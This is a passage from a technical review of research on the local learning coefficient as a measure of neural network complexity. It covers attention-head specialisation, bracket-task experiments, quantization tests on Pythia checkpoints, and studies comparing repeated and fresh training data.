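A single LLC for a whole model can hide changes that cancel or overlap. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, narrowed the measurement in two ways. The weight-refined LLC varies only the parameters of one component, such as an attention head, and holds the rest fixed. The data-refined LLC measures the loss on a chosen kind of text instead of the training mix. They applied both to the same two-layer language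 model, so these results also come from a single pass at a constant learning rate.

The refined coefficients do not add up to the coefficient of the whole model. In the earlier example of a coin with probability ½ + u + v, the loss (u + v)² has λ = ½. Fixing either parameter leaves the other with λ = ½, so the refined coefficients sum to 1. Each parameter looks essential because the other is fixed and cannot compensate. Two redundant heads could both have high refined coefficients for the same reason.

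The heads' curves started out similar and separated during training. When Wang and colleagues grouped the curves by shape with a standard clustering method, the groups matched the types they had assigned by examining what the heads do. These types were previous-token heads, current-token heads, induction heads, and heads that mainly help to predict multigrams (common token sequences, sometimes with gaps). This match supports the marker claim more strongly than the stages of the whole model do, because the estimates and the classification came from separate procedures. But the model has only 16 heads, and the researchers could not group them confidently from the final values alone.

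In the second layer, heads that had memorised more multigrams had higher coefficients, while heads that followed a simple procedure, such as induction or matching brackets, had lower ones. This agrees with the many-epoch experiments on addition tables, in which storing arbitrary entries raised the estimated coefficient faster than learning a rule did. So the connection between memorising and a higher coefficient does not require repeating the training set.

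The two induction heads had almost identical data-refined coefficients on the training mix, but one had a much higher coefficient on computer code. Wang and colleagues then disabled each head in turn to see which predictions worsened most. For the head with the higher coefficient, these involved more punctuation and special characters, as the researchers had expected from the difference in coefficients.

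They also found a new circuit connecting multigram heads in the first layer to heads in the second. To isolate simple multigrams, they measured the loss on text generated by a one-layer model, which can predict only simple patterns. On this text, the coefficients of the first-layer multigram heads began to fall during LM3. Further tests suggested that these heads were forgetting some simple sequences and starting to support the second-layer heads, which handle harder patterns such as nested brackets. For example, disabling the connection between the two sets of heads made the model worse at predicting nested brackets, and this effect appeared at about the expected time.

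Wang and colleagues say they cannot guarantee the values, although they expect the order of the heads to be right. Changing the data adds another problem, because even a model at a minimum of the loss on its training mix is generally not at a minimum on code. The remaining slope may lower some heads' values more than others. The tests with disabled heads matter because they do not depend on the sampler.

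### When a general solution comes first

Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, trained transformers on a version of the regression task with a limited variety of rules. At intermediate levels of variety, the transformers first behaved like ridge regression, a standard method that fits a line while penalising large coefficients. This method works for rules the model has never seen. Later the transformers specialised in the rules they had been trained on.

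The transformers learn the general solution before the specialised one, the reverse of the order in grokking. Carroll and colleagues explain this order by a trade-off between loss and complexity. The general solution is simpler, but the specialised solution is more accurate on the training distribution. They report that LLC measurements support this explanation.

When training sequences come from a limited set of rules, each rule recurs many times in a long run, even if every sequence is new. A model trained in a single pass can therefore still have something to memorise. Ordinary text has the same property, because the same facts recur in different words. The specialised solution also has a lower loss when future inputs come from the same set of rules, because knowing the set improves the predictions.

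### Choosing between two algorithms

The experiments so far mostly concern the marker claim. *Patterning* comes closest to testing the preference claim directly. In it, George Wang and Daniel Murfet tried to control which of two known algorithms a transformer learns.

The task is to say whether a sequence of up to 40 brackets is correctly nested. The training data leave out every sequence that has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but nests them wrongly, such as ")(". A model can therefore classify all the training data correctly either by checking the nesting or by counting the brackets of each type. Testing it on the omitted sequences shows which it does, because only a counting model accepts them. The original dataset has 200,000 sequences, and each model trains on it for five epochs, so the experiment falls between single-epoch and many-epoch training.

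If both algorithms have the same loss, the posterior should favour the one with the lower λ. Wang and Murfet estimated how giving more weight to each training sequence would change the LLC of each algorithm. The sequences that raised the LLC of nesting most were nearly correct, but had two extra closing brackets at the end, as in "(())))". Those that raised the LLC of counting most had almost equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. For each type, they made a new dataset by replacing some of the incorrect sequences with sequences of that type. They then trained 100 models on each of the two new datasets and 100 on the original.

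| Training data | Intended effect on the LLC | Measured effect on the LLC | Mean accuracy on the omitted sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | None | 0.310 |
| More "almost nested" sequences | Raise it for nesting | Rose for nesting, hardly changed for counting | 0.004 |
| More "almost equal" sequences | Raise it for counting | Fell for both, more for nesting | 0.497 |

An accuracy near 1 means the models check the nesting, and one near 0 means they count. On the "almost nested" data, all 100 models learned to count. Both changes moved the models toward the algorithm whose LLC had fallen relative to the other's, as the preference claim predicts.

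However, the second dataset did not work as designed. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change was too large for a method based on infinitesimal changes. The first dataset also involved a large change, replacing more than a third of the incorrect sequences.

Adding thousands of sequences with two extra closing brackets may simply have helped the model learn to count brackets sooner, since counting is an easy way to reject them. A control dataset that changed the examples just as much, but left the difference in LLC unchanged, would help separate this explanation from one based on the LLC. Without that control, the result shows that the LLC helped the researchers predict the effect of new data, but not that the LLC caused the effect.

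The results on the original data are evidence against a literal Bayesian reading. With 200,000 examples and equal losses, a difference of 1 in λ gives the simpler algorithm about 200,000 times as much posterior weight, ignoring smaller terms. Nearly every model should then learn the same algorithm, unless the two coefficients are almost equal. But some of the 100 models learned to count and others learned to check the nesting. Which one a model learned depended on its starting weights and the order of the data, so a lower coefficient at most made an algorithm more likely to be learned.

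The assumption of equal loss also matters, because a loss difference of 0.0006 would cancel a difference of 10 in λ. Two models with perfect accuracy can still differ by that much in loss, since they can give the right answers with different levels of confidence. Wang and Murfet describe the link between gradient descent and the posterior as a hypothesis, and they see their results as further evidence for it.

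They also retrained the small language model with more or less weight on tokens that induction helps to predict. Removing these tokens from the loss almost entirely prevented induction heads from forming, while extra weight made them form sooner. This is weak evidence for the preference claim, because training is unlikely to produce a circuit that no longer lowers the loss. The unweighted comparison runs repeated their data, and induction heads still formed. These runs reused about 4,000 steps' worth of text for up to 20,000 steps, so each passage appeared up to about five times.

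### Why the estimate rises in one setting and falls in another

In grokking, the LLC estimate falls as the network generalises, while in the language model it mostly rises as predictions on new text improve. Both observations can be right because the language model, like the toy model of superposition, is still reducing its loss. Each regularity it learns requires more of its parameters to stay near particular values, whereas the addition network has fewer such constraints once a rule replaces its memorised table. The direction of a change in the LLC estimate is therefore hard to interpret without also looking at the loss.

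A fall in the estimated learning coefficient is poor evidence of generalisation in a single-pass run. The regression model's estimate fell by 56 in total while the model became less reliable on large inputs. The coefficients of some attention heads, measured on simple text, fell as those heads lost what they had learned and took on another role. The dip in LM3's estimate may come from a remaining slope in the loss rather than from simplification. In Carroll and colleagues' account, the model that works on unseen rules is the simpler one, but training moves away from it.

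In the addition experiments, researchers could call the fall generalisation because they also measured accuracy on withheld sums. In a single-pass run on ordinary text, the loss on each new batch provides an equivalent test without extra computation, because the model has not yet trained on that batch. But this loss does not show how the model will behave on inputs unlike its training data. Hoogland and colleagues had to test their regression model on larger inputs to find that out.

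## What checkpoints of pretrained language models show

Pythia is a family of language models that the research group EleutherAI released in 2023 for studying how models change during training. The models range from 14 million to 12 billion parameters and all train on the same text in the same order. Each has 154 public checkpoints: one before training, ten at steps doubling from 1 to 512, and one every 1,000 steps from 1,000 to 143,000.

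A full run uses about 300 billion tokens, which is just under one pass over the Pile for the standard models. Apart from duplicates in the text, these models therefore see each passage at most once, and their training stops while the loss is still falling. A second set of models trained for the same number of steps on a deduplicated Pile of about 207 billion tokens, or about one and a half passes. The largest model with published LLC estimates has 6.9 billion parameters, about 2,000 times as many as the small language model that Hoogland and colleagues studied.

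### From volume to bits per parameter

Nobody can calculate the true learning coefficient of a model this large, so LLC estimates have to be checked another way. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) proposed checking them against how well the model compresses. If a model's parameters can vary freely without raising the loss, it should be possible to store them less precisely.

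Their argument starts from rounding. Suppose a computer stores each of d parameters on a grid with spacing h. Rounding moves the model somewhere within a small cell around its original position, and the volume of this cell is about h^d. When m = 1, the points whose loss is within ε of the minimum fill a volume of about ε^λ. Setting the two volumes equal gives the largest cell that the tolerance allows. Each parameter then needs about log₂(1/h) bits, which comes to

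b\* ≈ (λ/d) log₂(1/ε)

Halving the tolerance therefore adds half a bit per parameter in a regular model and less in a singular one.

Urdshals and colleagues also proved a more rigorous result about codes that first describe a model and then use it to describe the data. One such code exceeds the ideal length by λ log n to leading order, the same expression as in the free energy. The theorem assumes independent data and a model that can match the true distribution exactly. It concerns how briefly a solution can be described, so it is not evidence for or against the preference claim.

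The step from codes to rounding is less formal, because a cell can have the right volume and still extend outside the low-loss region. For the earlier loss (u + v)² and a tolerance of 0.0001, the volume rule allows a grid spacing of h = 0.1. At a corner of the cell, both parameters can be off by 0.05 in the same direction, which gives a loss of 0.01, a hundred times the tolerance. A grid with equal spacing in every direction has to be fine enough for the steepest one, so it gains little from the loss being constant along v = −u.

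If the rounding errors are random and spread evenly between −h/2 and h/2, rounding raises the loss near a minimum by an average of h²/24 times the total curvature. This expression doesn't include the learning coefficient λ, so rounding may measure curvature more than λ.

### The quantization test

Urdshals and colleagues quantized, or rounded, the parameters of Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They clipped parameters that exceeded a size limit and rounded the rest to an evenly spaced grid, choosing the limit that gave the lowest loss after rounding. For each checkpoint, they then found the smallest number of grid intervals that kept the increase in loss to 0.5 or less.

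Checkpoints with higher LLC estimates needed finer grids. Over long stretches of training, the required number of intervals grew almost linearly with the estimate, and straight-line fits had an R² of 0.98 or more. (R² is the share of the variation that the line accounts for.)

For these fits, Urdshals and colleagues used only checkpoints from steps 2,000 to 90,000. They left out the later checkpoints, which cover more than a third of each run, because the original runs seemed unstable. Starting at step 2,000 leaves out the very early period, when the small transformers changed most. The fits also exclude points within this range where the relation was not linear, which makes a high R² less surprising.

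The formula does not explain the result. It makes the number of bits linear in λ, so the number of intervals should grow exponentially with λ. An exponential looks straight over a short enough range, so the linear fits are consistent with the formula but don't confirm it. The bigger problem is that the formula predicts too few bits. At ε = 0.5, log₂(1/ε) equals 1, so the formula gives λ/d bits per parameter, which is at most half a bit. Even the coarsest grid in the experiment, with three values, takes about 1.6 bits per parameter. For a model with a billion parameters and an LLC estimate of 300, the formula gives 0.0000003 bits per parameter.

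The terms the formula omits must therefore dominate at this tolerance. The formula describes what happens as ε goes to zero, and a loss increase of 0.5 is far from zero. In the small language model, the entire stage in which induction formed lowered the loss by only 0.40. Urdshals and colleagues chose 0.5 because many of their loss curves bend sharply there, and they found similar patterns at other tolerances.

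Other ways of damaging the models gave less regular results:

| Method | Relation to the LLC estimate |
|---|---|
| Rounding, with the limit set at the largest parameter | Same direction, but worse linear fits |
| Replacing weight matrices with simpler approximations | Mostly as expected, but flat late in training for the 6.9-billion-parameter model |
| Adding noise in proportion to each parameter's size | Mostly as expected |
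| Adding noise of the same size to every parameter | No simple relation |
| Removing random attention heads, then retraining | Loss curves too irregular to compare |

The failure with equal-sized noise is a problem for the measurement claim because, of these methods, adding equal-sized noise is the most similar to the LLC estimator. The estimator's spring also treats a given change as equally large in every parameter. Urdshals and colleagues suggest that parameter growth during training may have affected this test. If so, it could have affected the LLC estimates too.

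### Two quantities that both rise

In all but the smallest Pythia models, the LLC estimate rose smoothly with training. Urdshals and colleagues plotted the required number of intervals against both the LLC estimate and the training step, and the curves looked much the same. They point out that this is expected, since the estimate increases with the step.

As with the two falling curves in modular addition, a shared trend is enough to produce a strong correlation. For example, a linear fit between the logarithm and the fourth root of the training step at steps 2,000, 4,000, 8,000, 16,000, 32,000 and 64,000 has an R² of 0.98. The quantization result therefore shows that models become harder to compress as their LLC estimates rise, but not that the estimate predicts compressibility better than the training step does.

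A stronger test would remove this shared trend. Researchers could compare changes between neighbouring checkpoints, or train several models to the same step with different learning rates and check whether those with higher estimates need finer grids. The smallest Pythia models might also help, because their estimates didn't rise smoothly. At step 90,000, the 14-million-parameter model had a very large estimate, and the quantization method also failed. This fits the proposed relation, but Urdshals and colleagues excluded the checkpoint because they suspected that training had become unstable there.

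### What an estimate in the hundreds implies

Urdshals and colleagues warn that their estimates are unrealistic, only in the hundreds for models with millions to billions of parameters, and that the inverse temperature affects the results in ways they don't fully understand. To limit this problem, they kept the settings fixed for each model and compared only checkpoints of the same model, assuming that the distortion stayed about the same throughout training.

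The estimate equals nβ, which they set to 30, times the average increase in loss from the checkpoint to the sampled models. An estimate of 100 therefore means that the sampled models' loss was on average 3.3 higher than the checkpoint's, and an estimate of 300 means that it was 10 higher. For comparison, a model that assigned equal probability to all of Pythia's roughly 50,000 tokens would have a loss of about 10.8.

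The sampled models had therefore lost much of what the checkpoint had learned. Their average loss may still be a repeatable measure of how badly noise damages a model, which could explain why it tracks compressibility. But the measurement claim is about parameter settings where the loss barely changes, and these samples are well outside that region.

### How far the samples travel

In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) measured this movement directly in Pythia-1B. They had the model predict each closing bracket in strings of nested brackets. After "( [", for example, the next closing bracket must be "]".

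Ji and colleagues first ran the standard sampler on five components and on the whole model at four checkpoints, using the loss on the bracket strings with γ = 100 and nβ = 636. After 160 steps, the weights had typically moved by three to seven times their usual size, depending on the step size. No chain ended in the region where the model's predictions were nearly unchanged, which they defined partly by an average divergence of at most 0.02.

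At least 21 of the 24 estimates at the smaller step size were negative, with a median of −172, because the chains had in effect trained the model on the bracket strings. For the final checkpoint, sampling the whole model lowered its loss on closing brackets from 1.38 to 0.81. The error from a remaining slope therefore also occurs in a real language model. It is probably larger here than on ordinary text, because Pythia was not trained specifically on bracket strings.

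A stronger spring would not solve the problem, because keeping the weights within 5 per cent of their usual size would require a γ of about 700,000, and the loss would then have almost no effect on the samples. Urdshals and colleagues used γ = 300, which allows an unconstrained direction to spread by more than twice the usual weight size in Pythia-1B. Their adaptive sampler and short chains might have produced a different spread, so the figures from Ji and colleagues do not transfer exactly.

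When samples move too far, the estimate can also rise simply because the checkpoint's loss falls. If the sampled models perform equally badly at every checkpoint, the estimate is nβ times the gap between their constant loss and the checkpoint's loss. Ji and colleagues found nearly this pattern in another set of whole-model estimates, made with a very low inverse temperature. Across all 154 checkpoints, the correlation between the estimate and the negative of the loss was about 0.99. After step 2,000, however, a constant loss for the sampled models accounted for only 18 to 49 per cent of the variation, so the estimate was not just an inverted loss curve.

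The small language model may show a similar effect. Its loss fell by 0.40 while induction formed. Multiplying this by nβ = 21.7 gives 8.7, close to the measured rise of 8.62 in the LLC estimate. The average loss of the sampled models therefore stayed almost the same during this stage, although it fell in every other stage. The noise may have been large enough to destroy the new induction circuit completely.

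### A known circuit in a pretrained model

Ji and colleagues wanted to compare the geometry around each checkpoint with a mechanism they had identified independently. They chose a bracket task because the correct procedure is known. A program can add each opening bracket to the top of a stack and remove it when the matching closing bracket arrives.

Pythia-1B only partly learns this task. With four kinds of bracket, its top prediction was right at 59.5 per cent of the positions where a closing bracket came next. Most of its errors were opening brackets, which are often legal there too. When Ji and colleagues considered only the four closing brackets, the model ranked the right one first 86 per cent of the time.

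The model has 128 attention heads and 16 MLPs, which are blocks that process each position separately. By disabling components and tracing their effects, Ji and colleagues assigned 26 of these 144 components to a five-stage circuit. The first stages encode the brackets and update the stack, and later stages read off the required type and turn it into a prediction. To check this, they removed the directions that encode the stack from the components that write it. Accuracy on new strings fell from 61.4 to 14.8 per cent, while removing random directions hardly changed it.

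To measure the geometry, they varied one component at a time and replaced the ordinary loss with the divergence from the checkpoint's own predictions, which makes every checkpoint an exact minimum. They excluded samples that changed the predictions too much. They then compared the resulting LLC estimates with the curvature of the divergence, which the Fisher information matrix describes. The Fisher trace is the sum of this curvature over all directions.

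At the final checkpoint, disabling a component tended to have a larger effect if its LLC estimate was higher. The rank correlation was 0.64 across all components, 0.80 among the MLPs and 0.51 among the heads. This comparison supports the marker claim better than the quantization test does, because all the components are at the same training step.

However, the Fisher trace ranked the components almost identically to the LLC estimate, with a rank correlation of 0.997. The correlation of 0.64 also depended on how Ji and colleagues scaled the changes. They had made the changes proportional to the size of the weights, and the correlation rose to 0.86 when they used changes of equal absolute size.

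On natural text containing brackets, the correlation fell to 0.16. This test had only 177 scored positions, against 5,493 in the synthetic test, and Ji and colleagues had not identified the circuit on natural text. The LLC estimate and Fisher trace agreed even more closely there, so poor sampling does not explain the fall. Scaling mattered here too, since the correlation was 0.56 when the changes were of equal absolute size.

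### Following the circuit through training

Ji and colleagues next asked whether a component's geometry changes at the same time as its causal effect, which is how much the predictions change when the component is disabled. They compared changes between neighbouring checkpoints and adjusted for the model's loss, weight size and training step. This removes much of the shared trend that weakens the quantization result.

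They compared three measures of the geometry. The first is the Fisher trace. The second is the LLC estimate at a very high inverse temperature, where it roughly counts the directions with appreciable curvature. The third, the gain Fisher, measures how sensitive the predictions are to a small change in the strength of a component's output. The table gives the median correlation between changes in each measure and changes in causal effect.

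| Measure | Component's own effect | Typical effect across all components | Own effect, 26 circuit components only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher trace | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Count of constrained directions | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Gain Fisher | 0.97 | 0.12 | 0.80 |

The Fisher trace follows the typical effect almost as well as it follows the component's own effect. It mostly reflects a trend across the whole model, so it would be a poor way to tell which component had started to perform a task.

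The count is more specific to each component, but it hardly follows the components in the known circuit. Ji and colleagues explain that these components grow stronger along directions that are already constrained, which increases the total curvature but not the count. The true learning coefficient has the same limitation, because it does not depend on how steep a constrained direction is. Even a perfect LLC measurement could therefore miss how a mechanism grows after its first version has formed.

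The gain Fisher performs best, but it is close to a small-scale version of the test it predicts. It measures the effect of slightly strengthening or weakening a component's output, and the test disables the component, which reduces that output to zero. The gain Fisher does not measure how freely the component's individual parameters can vary.

The choice of units also affects the trend during training. The table below gives half the Fisher trace of an attention head that reads the required bracket type. The middle column measures weight changes in absolute units, while the last column measures them relative to the size of the weights at each checkpoint.

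| Training step | Fixed units | Relative to current weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.045 | 0.002 |
| 512 | 0.041 | 0.008 |
| 2,000 | 0.033 | 0.012 |
| 8,000 | 0.023 | 0.016 |
| 32,000 | 0.031 | 0.043 |
| 143,000 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

During the first 8,000 steps, the same head's curvature falls by half in fixed units but grows eightfold relative to the weights. At these scales, whether the geometry becomes more or less constrained as the model learns therefore depends partly on how curvature is measured.

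A component's curvature can also change because other parts of the model change. For 33 components, Ji and colleagues combined weights from different checkpoints to separate the effect of a component's own weights from that of the rest of the model. The component's own weights accounted for only about a fifth of the change in its Fisher trace. The late rise in the trace came mainly from changes in earlier layers, while changes in the component's own weights would have lowered it slightly. So a rise in one attention head's LLC is not enough to show that the head itself has learned something.

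Measuring components separately can also miss roles they share. The eight heads in the first layer can partly replace one another, so disabling all of them together does far more damage than the sum of the effects of disabling each alone. The sum of their Fisher traces correlated with the sum of the individual effects (0.71) but not with the joint effect (0.03). A single LLC estimate for the whole group did not clearly reveal the redundancy either, as it was only 5.8 per cent below the sum of the separate estimates.

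### What the LLC adds to curvature

For a quadratic loss, the LLC estimate depends only on the curvature in each direction and the sampler's settings. Ji and colleagues calculated this quadratic part of the estimate for all 144 components at all 154 checkpoints. If some directions were clearly constrained and the rest completely free, the quadratic part would eventually plateau as the inverse temperature increased, and λ could be read from the plateau.

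The count did not plateau as the inverse temperature rose. With the localization fixed, raising the inverse temperature tenfold made the count about four times larger, and at the highest values calculated, each further tenfold increase multiplied it by seven to eight. The curvatures form a continuous range, so each increase brings weaker directions into the count. An LLC estimate for part of Pythia-1B therefore depends on the chosen resolution. This agrees with Chen and Murfet's view of inverse temperature as a control on detail, but it means that no single estimate can be called the component's coefficient.

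Close to the checkpoint, curvature accounted for nearly all of the estimate. In the direct tests, the next term in the expansion of the divergence contributed a median of less than 0.1 per cent. Because even a single head has about two million parameters, these tests would probably miss a few directions in which the divergence rises only as the fourth power of the distance. Such directions might affect the exact coefficient, but they would change a practical estimate very little.

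In the regression transformer, the LLC estimate and the total curvature sometimes moved in opposite directions, but this can happen even with a purely quadratic loss. For example, if one direction's curvature rises from 100 to 200 while ten others fall from 1 to 0.01, total curvature rises from 110 to about 200. With γ/nβ = 0.1, the LLC estimate falls from 5.0 to 1.0, because the ten flattened directions now contribute almost nothing to it. The estimate can therefore provide information that the total curvature doesn't, without providing any beyond the full set of curvatures. That can still be useful, since calculating the full set takes a lot of computation for a large model.

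LLC estimates from samples taken further from the checkpoint do reflect something beyond curvature. Ji and colleagues trained a probe, a simple decoder that uses the model's internal activity, to predict how far back the last unmatched opening bracket was. The probe became much more accurate as the model trained. Estimates from the wide-ranging sampler followed the probe's accuracy, with a median correlation of 0.46 after the adjustments, while none of the measures taken near the checkpoint did. But the correlation for changes between neighbouring checkpoints was only 0.02, so the estimates reflected the general course of learning but not when the ability appeared.

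Interactions between components also showed a small effect beyond curvature. One metric measures how changing one component alters the model's response to another. Its median correlation with the extra damage from disabling both was about 0.15, compared with 0.05 for control pairs. All these results come from one model and one artificial task, although repeating the main measurements on new bracket strings gave similar figures.

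### Susceptibilities and other markers

Some researchers now use susceptibilities, which measure how the sampled parameters near a checkpoint respond when one kind of text receives more weight. *Towards Spectroscopy*, by Gordon and colleagues (2026), looks for clusters in the susceptibilities of language models. *Patterning in Practice*, by Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), uses susceptibilities to reduce biases in a reward model, which scores another model's answers. The reward model has 9 billion parameters, according to Ji and colleagues.

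Susceptibilities suit the marker claim better than a single LLC does, because they can connect a component to a particular kind of text. Researchers can also test them by changing the data as the measurements suggest and checking whether the model changes as intended. Success would show that the measurements are useful, even if the underlying LLC values were wrong, but it wouldn't establish the preference claim. The calculation also still relies on samples from around the checkpoint, so it matters how far those samples have moved from it.

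Another measure from toy experiments does not show its clearest signal in pretrained models. Wang and Du (2026), in *Finite-Size Gradient Transport in Large Language Model Pretraining*, treat a model's gradients as loads on a random network. Wherever a load exceeds a threshold, part of it passes to neighbouring points, which may set off a cascade. They measure how the total size of the cascade grows with the number of parameters. In earlier experiments on grokking, including modular addition, the exponent of this growth crossed 1 near the time the model generalised.

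The exponent stayed close to 1 for most of training, without a sharp crossing, in Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters and in Pico-LM, another family of language models. The exponent is a different measure from the LLC, and for Pythia, Wang and Du had to use the differences between successive checkpoints instead of gradients. They also calculate each exponent by comparing models of different sizes at the same step. If larger and smaller models learned a skill at different times, the comparison could blur a transition that was sharp in each of them.

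## Experiments that vary repetition, and those still needed

Several groups have trained the same network on fresh and on repeated data, changing nothing else in the training. They measured loss, accuracy, or the routes that data take through the network. The LLC does not appear among their main measurements, and no published experiment appears to have tracked it while varying only repetition. These groups' results still help in designing such an experiment because they show what else changes when data repeat.

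### A few repeats barely change the loss

In *The Deep Bootstrap Framework*, Nakkiran, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2020) compared a network trained for 100 passes over 50,000 images with one trained for a single pass over 5 million. They generated the images with a diffusion model because no suitable collection was large enough. Both networks took the same number of steps with the same settings. At the end of training, both networks gave nearly the same average probability to wrong labels on new images. Across 500 randomly chosen architectures, the two results were often within 3 per cent of each other.

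This similarity may not extend to the LLC. Nakkiran and colleagues stopped both runs once the repeated run's training error had fallen to 1 per cent, roughly where grokking begins. The LLC also describes the loss, not the error rate, and the runs' test losses diverged sharply even though their error rates stayed close. Training to convergence on repeated images made the weights keep growing, so the network became overconfident, and a change in weight size can by itself alter an LLC estimate.

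In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) trained more than 400 language models with up to 8.7 billion parameters. They kept the computation fixed and reduced the amount of distinct text, always drawing the smaller datasets from the larger ones. The largest model's final validation loss was 0.5 per cent higher after four passes over 44 billion tokens than after one pass over 178 billion. Gains from repetition faded quickly beyond about 16 passes. In runs with 44 passes, the loss began to rise partway through training.

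Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, found that a token in the second pass was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 fresh tokens. With more passes, the penalty for repetition depended on the number of extra passes divided by the number of distinct tokens per parameter. Replaying one part of the dataset several times before moving to the next raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte compared with spreading out the same number of repeats. Experiments that vary repetition therefore need to control its spacing as well as its amount.

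Repetition can affect performance without changing the learning coefficient, λ. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) studies linear regression, where every minimum has the same λ. It compares one pass over the data with many, using the best learning rate for each, and analyses how much larger a one-pass dataset would have to be to match the repeated one. Any difference in performance there comes from how training uses the data.

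### Repetition can decide whether a network learns a task

The effect is much larger in small arithmetic tasks. In *Emergent properties with repeated examples*, Charton and Kempe (2024) trained transformers with 35 million parameters to multiply two whole numbers up to a million and give the remainder after division by 67. Every model in the table below was trained on 600 million examples, counting repeats, but the number of distinct examples varied.

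| Distinct examples | Average uses of each | Runs reaching 50% accuracy | Runs reaching 99% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 60 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 25 million | 24 | 13 of 25 | 6 of 25 |
| 50 million | 12 | 22 of 25 | 7 of 25 |
| 100 million | 6 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| New examples throughout | 1 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

The models trained on the fewest distinct examples overfitted, while those trained on the most did no better than guessing. Mixing a small repeated set with new examples also worked, and accuracy reached 68 per cent when 2.5 million examples were used 60 times each and 450 million were used once. Charton and Kempe distinguish this from grokking because they saw no long delay between fitting the training data and generalising.

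The bottom row is strong evidence against reading single-pass training as Bayesian inference. A model that guesses among 67 answers has a loss about 4 higher than one that has learned the rule, which adds about 2.4 billion to its free energy over 600 million examples. A model with 35 million parameters has a λ of at most 17.5 million, so the complexity term can offset at most about 350 million of this. The leading terms therefore favour the rule by more than 2 billion, and the other runs show that the architecture can represent a good solution, but none of the 30 single-pass models reached one. Repetition must have helped the optimiser reach the solution, since repeated examples carry less information than fresh ones.

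### Gradient noise matters less in a single pass

The proposed link between training and Bayesian sampling relies on noise in the gradients. In *Beyond Implicit Bias*, Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2023) varied that noise by changing the batch size. They trained two image classifiers and GPT-2-small, a language model with 124 million parameters. The noisier, small-batch runs eventually reached a lower test loss when the data repeated many times, but with fresh data, larger batches gave a lower loss after any given number of steps.

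They then reduced the noise during training by raising the batch size from 64 to 512 after 2,880 steps of single-pass language modelling. The loss dropped quickly and then followed the curve of a model that had used the larger batches from the start, apart from a shift in time. In a similar experiment, the switched model's predictions differed from a low-noise model's about as much as those of two low-noise models with different seeds differed from each other.

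If the noise level hardly affects which function a single-pass run learns, noise probably doesn't steer the run toward solutions with a lower λ. This weakens the most direct mechanism behind the preference claim. However, Vyas and colleagues compared average predictions on data like the training data. A bracket classifier that counts and one that checks nesting could agree on such data despite working differently. Similar predictions also don't necessarily mean similar weights, and the LLC depends on the weights around a checkpoint.

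### Delayed generalisation during pretraining

Something similar to grokking may still happen in a single pass. Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, studied ten checkpoints of OLMoE, a 7-billion-parameter language model that sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks. They counted a training passage as memorised once its loss fell and stayed low, and matched groups of these passages with similar benchmark questions. Accuracy on the questions rose only after the loss on the matching passages had levelled off, and the delay was longer for harder material.

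During this delay, similar passages began to take more similar routes through the experts, and the choice of experts became more consistent from layer to layer. These changes tracked benchmark accuracy much better than the loss did. They may therefore be an example of an internal change that does not show up in the loss, like the one the LLC revealed in modular addition.

The comparison with grokking is looser than the name suggests. Li and colleagues acknowledge that in a nearly single-pass run, a passage can have a low loss before the model has trained on it. A low loss therefore does not show that the model memorised the passage. The benchmark questions also test different skills from next-token prediction, and each checkpoint was instruction-tuned before the test. The correlations used only checkpoints from after accuracy began to rise steadily. For mathematics, the reported rank correlation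 of 0.949 is the value that four checkpoints with one tie would produce.

*Grokking vs. Learning* (Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues, 2025) measured the LLC but varied the size of the initial weights instead of repetition. The networks were trained on 70 per cent of the addition table for p = 113. Those with larger initial weights grokked, while those with smaller ones generalised without a long delay. Both learned the same circular representation of the numbers.

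The networks that learned steadily could lose far more of their weights before their accuracy fell, but this compressibility was unrelated to the LLC. Urdshals and colleagues had found that Pythia checkpoints with higher LLC estimates needed finer rounding of their weights. The results may differ because one study removed weights and the other rounded them. Another possible reason is that Manning-Coe and colleagues compared finished networks, whereas in Pythia the LLC estimates and the precision needed both rose over training, which could have produced the correlation.

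### Controls for all five tests

Five further experiments would separate the effects that these studies leave mixed together. All of them need many seeds, because chance has a large effect on when a network changes. In *Mapping the Solution-Set Structure of Grokking on Latin Squares*, Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained 30 networks on versions of the addition table for p = 97 with shuffled rows, columns and symbols. All 30 grokked, but the optimisation seed accounted for about 93 per cent of the variation in when. In a comparison of one run on fresh data with one on repeated data, most of the difference in timing could therefore be due to the seed.

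Giving both runs the same initial weights would remove part of this variation. A reasonable minimum is 100 seeds for small networks and ten for language models. Even the multiplication experiment's 30 failures out of 30 are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 10 per cent.

The experimenter should also choose the checkpoints at random before looking at the curves. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) shows how misleading a single checkpoint can be. At step 10,000, initial training on synthetic data seemed to improve a 500-million-parameter model's grammar score by 2.93 points. Averaged over six checkpoints, the effect was −0.28 points, and only two of the six showed a gain.

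Finally, the LLC has to provide information beyond what we can get from measurements that take less compute. The essential comparisons are with the loss, the training step, the weight norm (the overall size of the weights) and the Fisher trace, because each could account for part of what the LLC estimate appeared to show in the Pythia studies.

One could use half the seeds to predict an independently measured change from these four numbers, then add the LLC and check on the other half whether the prediction improves. The experimenter should use separate runs to choose the sampler's settings in advance, and report how far the samples move and how much their loss changes.

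### Fresh and repeated examples of one task

The simplest test is to train a small network on the same task with either fresh or repeated examples and compare the results. Modular addition has too few distinct examples for this. With p = 113, there are only 12,769 possible sums, so a run of 20,000 steps with 512 examples per step would use each sum about 800 times.

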